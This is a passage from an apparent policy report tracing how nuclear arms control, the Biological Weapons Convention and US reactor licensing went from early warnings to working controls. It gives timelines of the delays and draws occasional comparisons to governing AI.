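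Technical doubts did not end the talks. In the autumn of 1946 the commission's scientific committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, though the Soviet member called its findings hypothetical because the information was so limited. The Soviet position on inspection also softened, at least in public. Papers from Stalin's archive, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that a scientific adviser complained in October that Moscow seemed to oppose any checking. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the same history, Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and may never have wanted an agreement.

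At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but the Wilson Center history places it in the commission.) The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had effectively failed. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes another three years of talks. The commission rejected twelve Soviet amendments in 1947, declared an impasse in May 1948 and continued at the General Assembly's insistence until November 1949.

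By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, on 29 August 1949. (Wu gives 23 September, the day Truman announced it.) An American intelligence report from earlier that year had put the earliest possible date at 1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. The United States had kept building bombs throughout the talks, and its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. If the purpose of a treaty was to stop the arms race before it began, governments had four years after Hiroshima, and just over three after Baruch's speech, to agree on one.

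### How much of the support was real

While it was the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States officially offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe examine how this happened and how much the offer was worth. They give several reasons why such a radical plan got so far: people expected the next war to destroy whole cities, the Second World War had just discredited ordinary politics, governments were already building new international institutions, and the atomic scientists who campaigned for control had enormous prestige. As far as Zaidi and Dafoe can tell, the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report sincerely believed the plan could work.

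Many of the powerful people who backed international control were only weakly committed to it. Some supported it because it was popular and they expected to blame the Soviets if it failed. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress or another agency from taking over atomic diplomacy. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the American lead to last for decades. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, around when Baruch presented the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this support "tenuous and cynical". They also note that Stimson made the case for international control to the Cabinet just before retiring, when it carried little personal risk, and suggest that officials about to leave office may be worth approaching with idealistic proposals.

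Sincere supporters of international control also had trouble. News of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything, and Wu reports that support for international control fell in polls whenever the question mentioned bomb secrets. Scientists put much of their energy that year into a domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegation to pull out of the talks.

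Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. They can imagine success only in a very different world, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also thinks that Stalin would not have accepted the plan, and the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, whom Summerscales interviewed, calls it a "long shot". Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

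These verdicts mostly concern 1946, while Bohr had wanted to start in 1944. Stalin's crash programme began only after Hiroshima, which slightly supports Bohr. But a smaller Soviet programme already existed, and Soviet spies had been reporting on the American one, so an approach in 1944 would have told Stalin little new. It might have improved the odds somewhat, but they would still have been poor. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one, and that a single episode can't show how often such plans fail.

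### Smaller agreements

After 1949 governments worked on smaller pieces of the problem. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency was much weaker than the one planned in 1946. It could inspect nuclear facilities but had no monopoly over them, which was roughly the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had judged inadequate.

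Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and France in 1960. Between 1958 and 1961 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, pressed the General Assembly for a narrower deal, in which countries with nuclear weapons would not pass them on and the rest would not acquire them. The Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution to this effect in 1961. It was not binding, but it contained the basic bargain of the later treaty, and it was far easier to accept than Baruch's plan because no country had to give up weapons it already had.

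Few experts thought the spread of nuclear weapons would stop. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study given to Kennedy a month earlier had listed eight countries likely to acquire them within ten years, including Sweden, Australia and Japan.

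### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were also trying to ban nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to inspect the site. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and the Americans wanted seven.

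Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. Each extra inspection would make cheating harder to hide, but it would also give foreign inspectors another chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but generally allowed them underground.

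The two sides failed to agree on a complete test ban partly because they were four inspections a year apart, but Daley notes that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Still, verification clearly determined what the treaty covered. Governments banned the tests they could monitor from outside and left out those that required on-site inspections. This made the treaty quick to conclude, and it entered into force that October, but the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and still has not entered into force.

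A researcher who recorded only "test ban, 1963" would therefore get a misleadingly short lag. Daley expects a similar trade-off if the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI training, because records that prove compliance may also reveal valuable secrets.

### The treaty of 1968

In October 1964, China became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon. Serious negotiations on a treaty against further spread began in Geneva the next year. The United States submitted a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own in September. They spent much of the next two years arguing over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, especially West Germany. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

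The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, on their nuclear materials, and in return they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The nuclear powers also agreed to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but the treaty set no timetable.

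The early treaty had large gaps. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Israel had secretly built a bomb in 1967. Inspectors looked mainly at what governments chose to declare. Robichaud compares the treaty in those years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier.

Governments strengthened the non-proliferation system after shocks. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of equipment they would sell only under safeguards. By 1975 the number of parties to the treaty had grown from 46 to 91. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded with stricter inspection rules, which countries may choose whether to accept. By Robichaud's count, it took three decades to build a strong and nearly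 universal system.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. It's hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this. Robichaud also credits American and Soviet promises to protect their allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or military force, and a growing belief that respectable countries don't build nuclear weapons. The treaty was so weak at first that it probably made only a modest difference in the early years.

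### Twenty-two years, ten years or never

| Event | Date | Years since Bohr's memorandum | Years since the Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (Bohr's memorandum, secret at the time) | July 1944 | 0 | |
| Official recognition (declaration by three governments) | November 1945 | 1.4 | |
| Formal proposal (Baruch Plan) | June 1946 | 1.9 | 0 |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| First Irish proposal | October 1958 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
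| Signature of the NPT | July 1968 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Entry into force | March 1970 | 25.7 | 23.7 |
| Operative control (first safeguards agreement under the NPT, with Finland) | February 1972 | 27.6 | 25.7 |
| Binding ban on existing arsenals, accepted by their owners | None by December 2026 | More than 82 | More than 80 |

The NPT was signed 22 years after the Baruch Plan, the first formal proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, and entered into force just under 24 years after it. Neither interval measures how long a proposed rule took to become binding, because the NPT did not enact the Baruch Plan. Baruch proposed to abolish national nuclear arsenals and put the dangerous parts of the industry under international management. The NPT left the arsenals in place and the industry in national hands.

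The Irish proposal of 1958 is the natural starting point for a rule against the further spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty was signed just under ten years later and entered into force a little over eleven years after the proposal. That is fairly quick for a global treaty, though three more countries tested nuclear weapons or built them in secret while it was under discussion.

The rule that Baruch proposed has still not taken effect. A treaty adopted in 2017 bans nuclear weapons outright, but none of the nine countries that have them has joined, so it does not bind them. By that measure, nuclear weapons are an unfinished case with a lag of at least 80 years. Leaving the case out of an average because it has no end date would make governments look faster than they are.

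The right nuclear precedent for AI depends on the kind of rule. The NPT is the better guide to a rule that stops new countries or companies from building dangerous systems while the leaders keep theirs, and it suggests a wait of ten years or more. A rule that makes the leaders stop or hand over control is much closer to the Baruch Plan, and the nuclear record contains no example of such a rule succeeding. The often-quoted figure of 22 to 24 years is too long for the first kind of rule and far too optimistic for the second.

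### The treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the lapse mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. In March, President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

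The NPT remains in force, with about 190 members. In May, they failed to agree on a closing document at the review conference they hold every five years, even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

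## Biological weapons: a treaty agreed quickly without inspections

In 1972, after only about three years of negotiation, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans weapons that spread disease or poisons made by living things. It is probably the best example of governments agreeing quickly to give up a whole class of weapons, whereas no country with nuclear weapons has accepted a treaty banning them. But the BWC has no inspectors, and the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme a few months before signing.

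### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war. It entered into force in February 1928. Several states reserved the right to retaliate, which in the view of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reduced the protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first.

Preparing for germ warfare remained legal. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a study for the US National Defense University, reports that the Soviet military secretly ordered a biological weapons programme in 1928. Its scientists used chemicals and radiation to look for deadlier strains of anthrax. In 1937 one of its researchers unknowingly caught plague during an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. NTI lists programmes in six other countries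 during the Second World War, some purely defensive.

The disarmament conference that broke up in 1936 failed to ban either biological or chemical weapons. After the Second World War, diplomats usually discussed biological weapons together with chemical, nuclear and conventional ones, and for more than twenty years they reached no agreement on biological weapons.

In August 1967 a diplomat at the UK Mission to the United Nations (1967) wrote to Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who had proposed a treaty on germ warfare in an article. The diplomat agreed that disarmament ought to be easier in this field than in others, but expected the Soviet Union to refuse adequate inspections and the United States to refuse a treaty without them. The United States eventually accepted a treaty without adequate inspections.

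### Separating germs from gas

On 6 August 1968, five weeks after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Britain gave the Geneva disarmament committee a working paper that proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical ones. It followed with a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. Fred Mulley, the minister in charge, told the House of Commons that taking biological weapons first would probably allow "more rapid progress" (Hansard, 1969).

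The United States had wanted a study of verification before anyone drafted a treaty. A week before Britain submitted its draft, the American ambassador told the committee that "we are not clear in our own minds" whether a separate treaty was desirable, according to a chronology by CBW Events, which tracks diplomacy on chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon settled the American position on 25 November 1969 by renouncing all biological warfare and ordering the military to plan the disposal of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

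The Soviet Union and its allies at first wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons*, a short history printed with the treaty, records their argument that a separate biological ban might intensify the chemical arms race. But on 30 March 1971, they introduced a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called this a "sudden change in policy".

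Michael Guhin's memo *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, written for Henry Kissinger at the White House that same day, offers a partial explanation. The Soviet Union apparently assumed that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. Ratification took nearly four more years, and by then the treaty already existed. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, the committee finished its work on 28 September, and the BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

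The treaty entered into force almost three years later, once 22 governments had ratified it, including the American, British and Soviet ones. Much of that delay came from the Senate dispute over tear gas and herbicides that also held up the Geneva Protocol, though the dispute had nothing to do with biological weapons. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously in December 1974.

| Event | Date | Years since the Geneva Protocol | Years since the British working paper |
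|---|---|---|---|
| Official recognition (Geneva Protocol) | June 1925 | 0 | |
| British working paper | August 1968 | 43.1 | 0 |
| Formal proposal (British draft) | July 1969 | 44.1 | 0.9 |
| American renunciation | November 1969 | 44.4 | 1.3 |
| Soviet change of position | March 1971 | 45.8 | 2.6 |
| Signature of the BWC | April 1972 | 46.8 | 3.7 |
| Entry into force | March 1975 | 49.8 | 6.6 |
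| Operative control with a way to check compliance | None by December 2026 | More than 101 | More than 58 |

Biological weapons have no single published warning like the 1974 paper on CFCs, so the table starts with official recognition. Like the time given for the last stage of the chemical weapons talks, the 3.7 years from working paper to signature leave out the decades it took to reach that stage.

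The last row treats this case as unfinished because the BWC still has no system for checking compliance. The ban did not control the largest programme, the Soviet Union's, which broke it for years without anyone proving it. Operative control could instead be dated to December 1975, the end of the nine months the treaty gave its members to destroy their weapons. But the United States had already begun disposing of its stocks because of Nixon's order, and the Soviet Union ignored the deadline.

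### Why the last stage was short

Negotiating over biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which were harder to ban, made a treaty easier to reach. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale, and many states kept them to deter an attack or to retaliate. Few states saw the same need for biological weapons, and Canada, France and Britain had shut down their programmes in the 1950s.

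American officials also saw little military use for biological weapons. Disease spreads unpredictably and may reach the attacker's own side, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon had given up the weapons before serious negotiations began, so the treaty required very little of the United States. This probably explains why Washington dropped its insistence on inspections. The United States was disarming whether or not other countries did, so it had less need to check on them.

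Inspections would also have been hard to design. The BWC bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so the same culture of bacteria may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Mulley told Parliament that no advance inspection could guarantee that a country wasn't secretly making biological weapons. He relied instead on investigating complaints afterwards, which he noted had not been done in the past.

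*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) states that the Americans and Soviets deleted a ban on research and on-site verification provisions from the British draft. Mulley's remarks suggest that the verification provision was closer to investigating complaints than to routine inspection. Either way, the final text was weaker, and the British were unhappy with it at first. Press headlines from August 1971, listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, report that Britain refused to sponsor the joint draft and was trying to improve it. By late September, Britain had become a co-sponsor.

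Under the final text, a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1971, partly because it considered its international controls inadequate. No member used the complaints procedure until 2022, when Russia made accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The Council declined to investigate.

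### What the Soviet Union did next

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the new programme to about 1972. Both accounts put the decision before the signing ceremony, so the Soviet Union joined the treaty in bad faith.

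Zilinskas attributes the programme partly to the poor state of Soviet biology. Scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country found that they could get support by emphasising its military uses. The programme aimed to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains, including bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. One branch, codenamed Ferment, worked on weapons against people, and another, Ekology, on weapons against animals and crops. Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian agency founded in 1974, did much of the work and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

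The outside world got its first strong clue by accident, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Western newspapers were covering the outbreak widely by March 1980. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet for the public, the Defense Intelligence Agency later accused the Soviet Union of developing disease agents as weapons.

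Without access to Sverdlovsk, nobody could prove that the anthrax had come from the military facility there. After the Soviet collapse, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues went to the city, worked out where the victims had been and published the results in *Science* in 1994. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and farm animals had died of anthrax further along the same line. Contaminated meat, the Soviet explanation for the outbreak, would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

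Outsiders learned about the wider programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and others talked later. In 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the BWC, President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had violated it. Most details still come from former employees, because Russia has never released the documents. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have returned to claiming that the programme was purely defensive, and outsiders still cannot enter Russia's military biological institutes.

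### The attempt to add inspections

The members of the BWC first tried to make up for the missing inspections with transparency. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their biological work each year. In 1991 they expanded the exchange and asked a group of government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993, examined 21 measures, and concluded that none would be enough alone but some combinations could help. In September 1994, more than 22 years after the treaty opened for signature, a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

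The group negotiated from 1995 to 2001. By May 2001 its chairman had a complete draft, which included declarations of relevant facilities, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. Even simple questions were hard to settle because of the biology. Russia, for example, wanted the protocol to include threshold quantities, but a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so a low inventory is weak evidence of compliance.

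The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and could expose commercial and defence secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for possible AI agreements, emphasises the concern about companies' proprietary information. According to *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol* (Mathews, 2022), the talks ended in August 2001 and attempts to restart them, including one in 2011, failed.

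The American rejection ended the negotiations, but it may not have been the only obstacle to a deal. Several governments that later called for the talks to resume had taken positions in the 1990s that made agreement harder.

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when a review conference created a new working group that decides by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven subjects. The group's mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2026), covers "possible legally-binding measures".

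CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of their draft report. But agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and on the session's first day some delegations objected to wording already agreed in informal talks. Even full agreement on the report would not create any inspectors. The draft proposes another working group to discuss verification, and in August delegates still disagreed about whether the arrangements that group would discuss could be legally binding.

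The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The chair had warned in August that some measures might have to wait for the 2032 review conference unless members found a way to put them into effect at the 2027 conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, feared that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

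### A lasting norm or false assurance

At the opening of that session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the BWC had "helped prevent this horror" for over 50 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. CBW Events argues more modestly that the treaty, despite lacking institutions and formal verification, had a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared.

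The Biological Weapons Convention probably strengthened an existing reluctance to have biological weapons, though nobody can say how many countries would have built them without it. The treaty has 189 members, and governments accused of having biological weapons deny it, whereas nuclear powers defend their arsenals openly. But four Western countries had given up their programmes before the treaty opened for signature. Embarrassment about having the weapons also predates the treaty. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer a biological attack in kind, and his colleagues in the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion.

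Wasil and colleagues judge the BWC more harshly, pointing out that it failed to detect the Soviet violation, which defectors exposed. They blame its lack of verification and its reliance on countries to report on themselves. Iraq is a second example. It signed the treaty in 1972 and built biological weapons before ratifying it in 1991. UN inspectors got Iraq to admit to the weapons in 1995, using powers from the Gulf War ceasefire rather than the BWC.

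"False assurance" is only partly right, since not everyone was fooled. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the BWC existed, so its decision to disarm did not rest on trust in Soviet compliance, which it publicly questioned from 1980. But the treaty lacked a way to confirm suspected violations. Thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Yeltsin's admission. Inspections might have shortened that delay, though Biopreparat's civilian cover would have made its purpose hard to establish. Mulley had objected to inspections in 1969 because purpose is hard to establish.

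## Nuclear power: how licensing laws became working controls

Governments have brought nuclear energy under control much faster through domestic law than by treaty. President Truman signed the first American Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and seven weeks after Bernard Baruch presented his plan for international control. But the permits and safety standards for reactors came later, some of them decades later.

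### A monopoly within a year

In the autumn of 1945, supporters of a War Department bill to create an atomic energy agency hoped to push the bill through Congress, but atomic scientists and others demanded longer hearings. Most of the fight was over whether soldiers or civilians would run the agency, as Mazuzan and Walker (1984) recount in *Controlling the Atom*, a history they wrote at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Civilians won control, with some concessions to the military.

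The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body. Under the Act, only the government could own fissionable material (the fuel for reactors and bombs) or the plants that made and used it. In the Act's opening section, Congress wrote that "unknown factors are involved" and that it expected to revise any law on the subject from time to time.

The monopoly was quick to set up partly because no company had a reactor to lose and officials did not need technical standards to keep companies out. The AEC took over the wartime bomb programme on 1 January 1947, so the ban on private nuclear energy was working within 17 months of Hiroshima.

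The act did much less about reactor accidents, because the AEC owned the reactors and had to regulate itself. In June 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller. That month seems the best date for official recognition of the accident hazard, since no single published warning stands out.

Teller's committee could not learn by trial and error, because a single bad mistake near a city could endanger everyone in it. It asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of something worse, and if it succeeded, the designers had to try again. The committee's first engineer thought safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. Teller's friends called the group the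 "Committee for Reactor Prevention", but it could only give advice.

### Letting companies in

By 1953 American officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to develop civilian nuclear power. Congress was holding hearings on new bills by early May 1954, and on 30 August a second Atomic Energy Act became law. It allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. It also required the AEC to promote the new industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons.

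Congress (1954) opened the act's licensing chapter with a section headed "License Required". No company could run a reactor until the AEC had approved it, so slow rule-writing delayed the companies rather than leaving the public unprotected. CFC makers, by contrast, kept producing while governments argued. American AI companies are more like the CFC makers, because they already build and release their systems without a licence.

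Harold Price, an AEC lawyer, led the group that wrote the rules. The group consulted utilities, equipment makers, chemical companies and research organizations in March 1955 and published a draft reactor rule in April. One of the lawyers later remembered the overtime and how many secretaries resigned. The AEC published the final version on 19 January 1956. That date still appears in the current text of the rule, eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*.

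The radiation limits for workers and the public took longer. The AEC proposed them in July 1955, and they took effect on 28 February 1957, according to its press release, *AEC Issues Effective Regulation on Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (1957). The AEC took most of the numbers from an expert committee that already published recommended limits, so it did not have to work them out itself.

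### From application to operating licence

By the autumn of 1957, a company that wanted to build a power reactor had to go through five steps:

1. The company applied, with a description of the reactor and the site and a hazards report. The AEC adapted the report from the one it already required for its own reactors, which covered possible accidents, weather, earthquakes, drainage and the people living nearby.
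2. The AEC's staff reviewed the hazards. So did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's group, which sent its own recommendation to the commissioners.
3. The AEC held a public hearing.
4. If the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk, it issued a construction permit. The company did not need a finished design.
5. After construction, the AEC checked that the plant met its safety requirements and issued an operating licence, which let the company load fuel and start the reactor.

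In 1955 the hazards branch, which did these reviews, had only one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. A year later it had fourteen professionals.

The public hearing became compulsory only because of an argument about insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, which seemed too little for a serious accident, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government covered more. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 added $500 million of government cover. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), another history by NRC staff, says Senator Clinton Anderson picked that figure rather arbitrarily. Anderson also attached three reforms to the act: compulsory hearings, a permanent legal basis for the safeguards committee, and publication of the committee's reports on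 licence applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because it badly wanted the insurance.

| Event | Date | Years since official recognition | Years since the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official recognition (Reactor Safeguard Committee) | June 1947 | 0 | |
| Formal proposal (licensing bills) | Spring 1954 | about 7 | |
| Enactment and entry into force of the 1954 Act | August 1954 | 7.2 | 0 |
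| First reactor licensing rules | January 1956 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Operative control (first construction permits for large private plants) | May 1956 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Radiation limits in effect | February 1957 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| First operating licence for a private reactor | August 1957 | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| Liability law and compulsory hearings | September 1957 | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| First operating licence for a large private plant | September 1959 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
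| Rules on where to put reactors | June 1962 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| General design criteria | February 1971 | 23.7 | 16.5 |
| Regulator separate from the promoter | January 1975 | 27.6 | 20.4 |

The AEC issued its first construction permits for large private plants 20 months after the 1954 Act, and that interval is the best measure of the lag from statute to working control. The seven years between official recognition of the hazard and the Act overstate the government's delay, because private reactors were illegal during that time.

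The AEC could issue permits that early because it judged each application separately, without general safety standards, which engineers knew too little to write. It first proposed siting rules in 1959, withdrew them after critical comments and adopted a revised version in 1962. It did not publish its general design criteria until 1971. These set minimum requirements for features such as emergency cooling and containment.

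By then the AEC had approved many of the plants the criteria were meant for. Between 1963 and 1969 it issued 38 construction permits for reactors larger than 515 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. A government can probably have a permit system working within two years if it lets officials decide case by case, but the written standards may take another fifteen years.

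### Britain after Windscale

Britain passed its licensing law after an accident. In October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Radioactive iodine spread over the countryside, and officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in July 1959, 21 months after the fire, and an inspectorate began work in 1960.

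The law's licensing requirement did not apply to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran Windscale, so it did not fix the problem there. Britain was also about to open its first commercial nuclear power stations, which needed licensing and insurance anyway. The fire may have sped up the law, but it's hard to say by how much.

The United States had a similar gap, because the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing rules covered private reactors but not its own. In January 1961 an accident at SL-1, a small government test reactor in Idaho, killed three technicians.

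### What accidents changed

Once a regulator exists, it can change its rules without waiting for a new law. Four accidents give some idea of how long the changes take.

| Accident | Response | Years to adoption | Years until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, October 1957 | British licensing act | 1.7 | about 2.5 |
| Browns Ferry, March 1975 | American fire protection rule | 5.7 | 5.9 |
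| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | American emergency planning rule | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Japanese law creating a new regulator | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The Browns Ferry fire in Alabama started when a technician used a candle to look for air leaks near electrical cables. It burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The plant had backup systems, but a single fire could damage the cables to several of them at once. The NRC, which was two months old at the time of the fire, issued guidance on fire protection in 1976 but did not adopt a binding rule until November 1980.

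The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, led to a binding rule about four times as fast. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from one of the plant's reactors. The operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation got out.

The licensing system had been working for more than twenty years when the accident happened, but regulators had long concentrated on a different kind of accident, the sudden break of a large pipe. They had paid much less attention to small failures made worse by confused operators. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

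The NRC stopped issuing operating licences and did not grant another full-power licence until August 1980. That month it adopted a rule requiring each plant to have an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles. It also tightened operator training, testing and licensing, but did not finish rewriting its operator licensing rules until 1987. The industry moved faster. The Option Space, a blog about what AI governance can learn from past disasters, notes that by December 1979 nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a voluntary body that inspects plants and compares their performance. It was working on training and safety within nine months of the accident.

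The evacuation rule had a flaw: the NRC could not force state governments to take part in planning, so a state could try to block a finished plant by refusing. New York did this at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service. Massachusetts tried the same at Seabrook, over the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided to assume that officials would help in a real emergency, and in 1990 it licensed Seabrook.

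Japan had nuclear regulators before the Fukushima accident, but the main one belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the plant. Parliament voted for an independent regulator in June 2012, and it opened that September. Its new safety standards took effect in July 2013, 2.3 years after the accident. The first reactor restarted under them in August 2015.

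These accidents all happened in countries that already had nuclear experts in government, and most had regulators too. They therefore provide little evidence of how fast a country could act on a hazard that no agency was following.

### Too close to the industry

Critics have accused American nuclear regulators both of being too lenient with the industry and of restricting it too heavily. The charge of leniency mostly concerns the AEC, which was supposed to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, worried that this "great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

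The best-known evidence comes from January 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor near Detroit. This type was more complicated than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's safeguards committee reported that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The AEC refused to give the report to Michigan's governor, and would let its overseers in Congress see it only if they kept it confidential. In August the AEC voted three to one to grant a construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, said that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do".

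Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) adds that the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review. This doesn't quite fit the dates in Walker and Wellock, who put the vote on 2 August and the ceremony on 8 August. Still, Strauss had told Congress in June, before the AEC had decided, that he planned to attend.

Labour unions challenged the construction permit and won in an appeals court, but the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The Court reasoned that the permit only let the company build the reactor, and that the company still had to show the reactor was safe before it could get a licence to run it. That argument has some force, but it is harder to refuse a licence to a plant that already exists. The reactor got its licence, and part of its fuel melted in October 1966,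 without harming the public.

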